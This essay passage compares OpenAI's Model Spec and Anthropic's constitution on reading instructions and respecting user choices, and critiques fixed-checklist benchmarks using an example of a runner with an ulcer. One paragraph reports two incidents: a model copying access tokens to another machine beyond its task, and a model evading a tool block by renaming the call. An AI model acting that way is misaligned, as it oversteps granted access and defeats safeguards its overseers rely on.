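The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" and "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping" among its defaults, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the 2025 version, OpenAI says it wants models to understand users' goals and clarify uncertain details, but also to help users make their own decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* covers the "letter and spirit" of instructions. Models should fill in what an instruction leaves open while keeping side effects under control.

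When instructions conflict, the 2025 version also ranks explicit ones above implicit ones from the same level of authority, and later ones above earlier ones, according to the summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. If the runner's profile suggests an interest in long explanations but the runner writes "Just one sentence, please", the assistant should write one sentence.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make, and to care about their long-term well-being. These aims can conflict, and Anthropic mostly leaves Claude to weigh them. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company generally prefers broad principles to rules that a model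 follows mechanically, apart from a few firm limits for high-stakes cases.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job running. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on a programming tool by calling the tool under another name.

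Following a request literally can also do harm. If a runner with a stomach ulcer asks for "the strongest painkiller I can buy", the assistant should warn them that ibuprofen can make the ulcer worse. The user's right to decide doesn't justify leaving out the warning, because people can't make a good decision about a risk they have forgotten.

The assistant can respect both concerns by mentioning the ulcer and leaving the choice to the runner. This is harder for an agent that orders the painkiller itself, because ordering anything makes the choice for the runner, so it should ask first. An agent that warns the runner and one that silently orders something else would both satisfy a checklist item such as "takes the ulcer into account", but splitting it into two items would distinguish them.

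The user's right to decide also affects which items should stay on the list. If the runner writes, "Only the pain, please, I don't need tips for next time", an assistant that leaves out prevention is following the instruction. LifeSim-Eval fixes its lists before the conversation starts, so the assistant would still lose the point. A benchmark that respects the user's decisions would have to remove the item once the runner declines the tips, and could reasonably penalize an assistant that gives them anyway.
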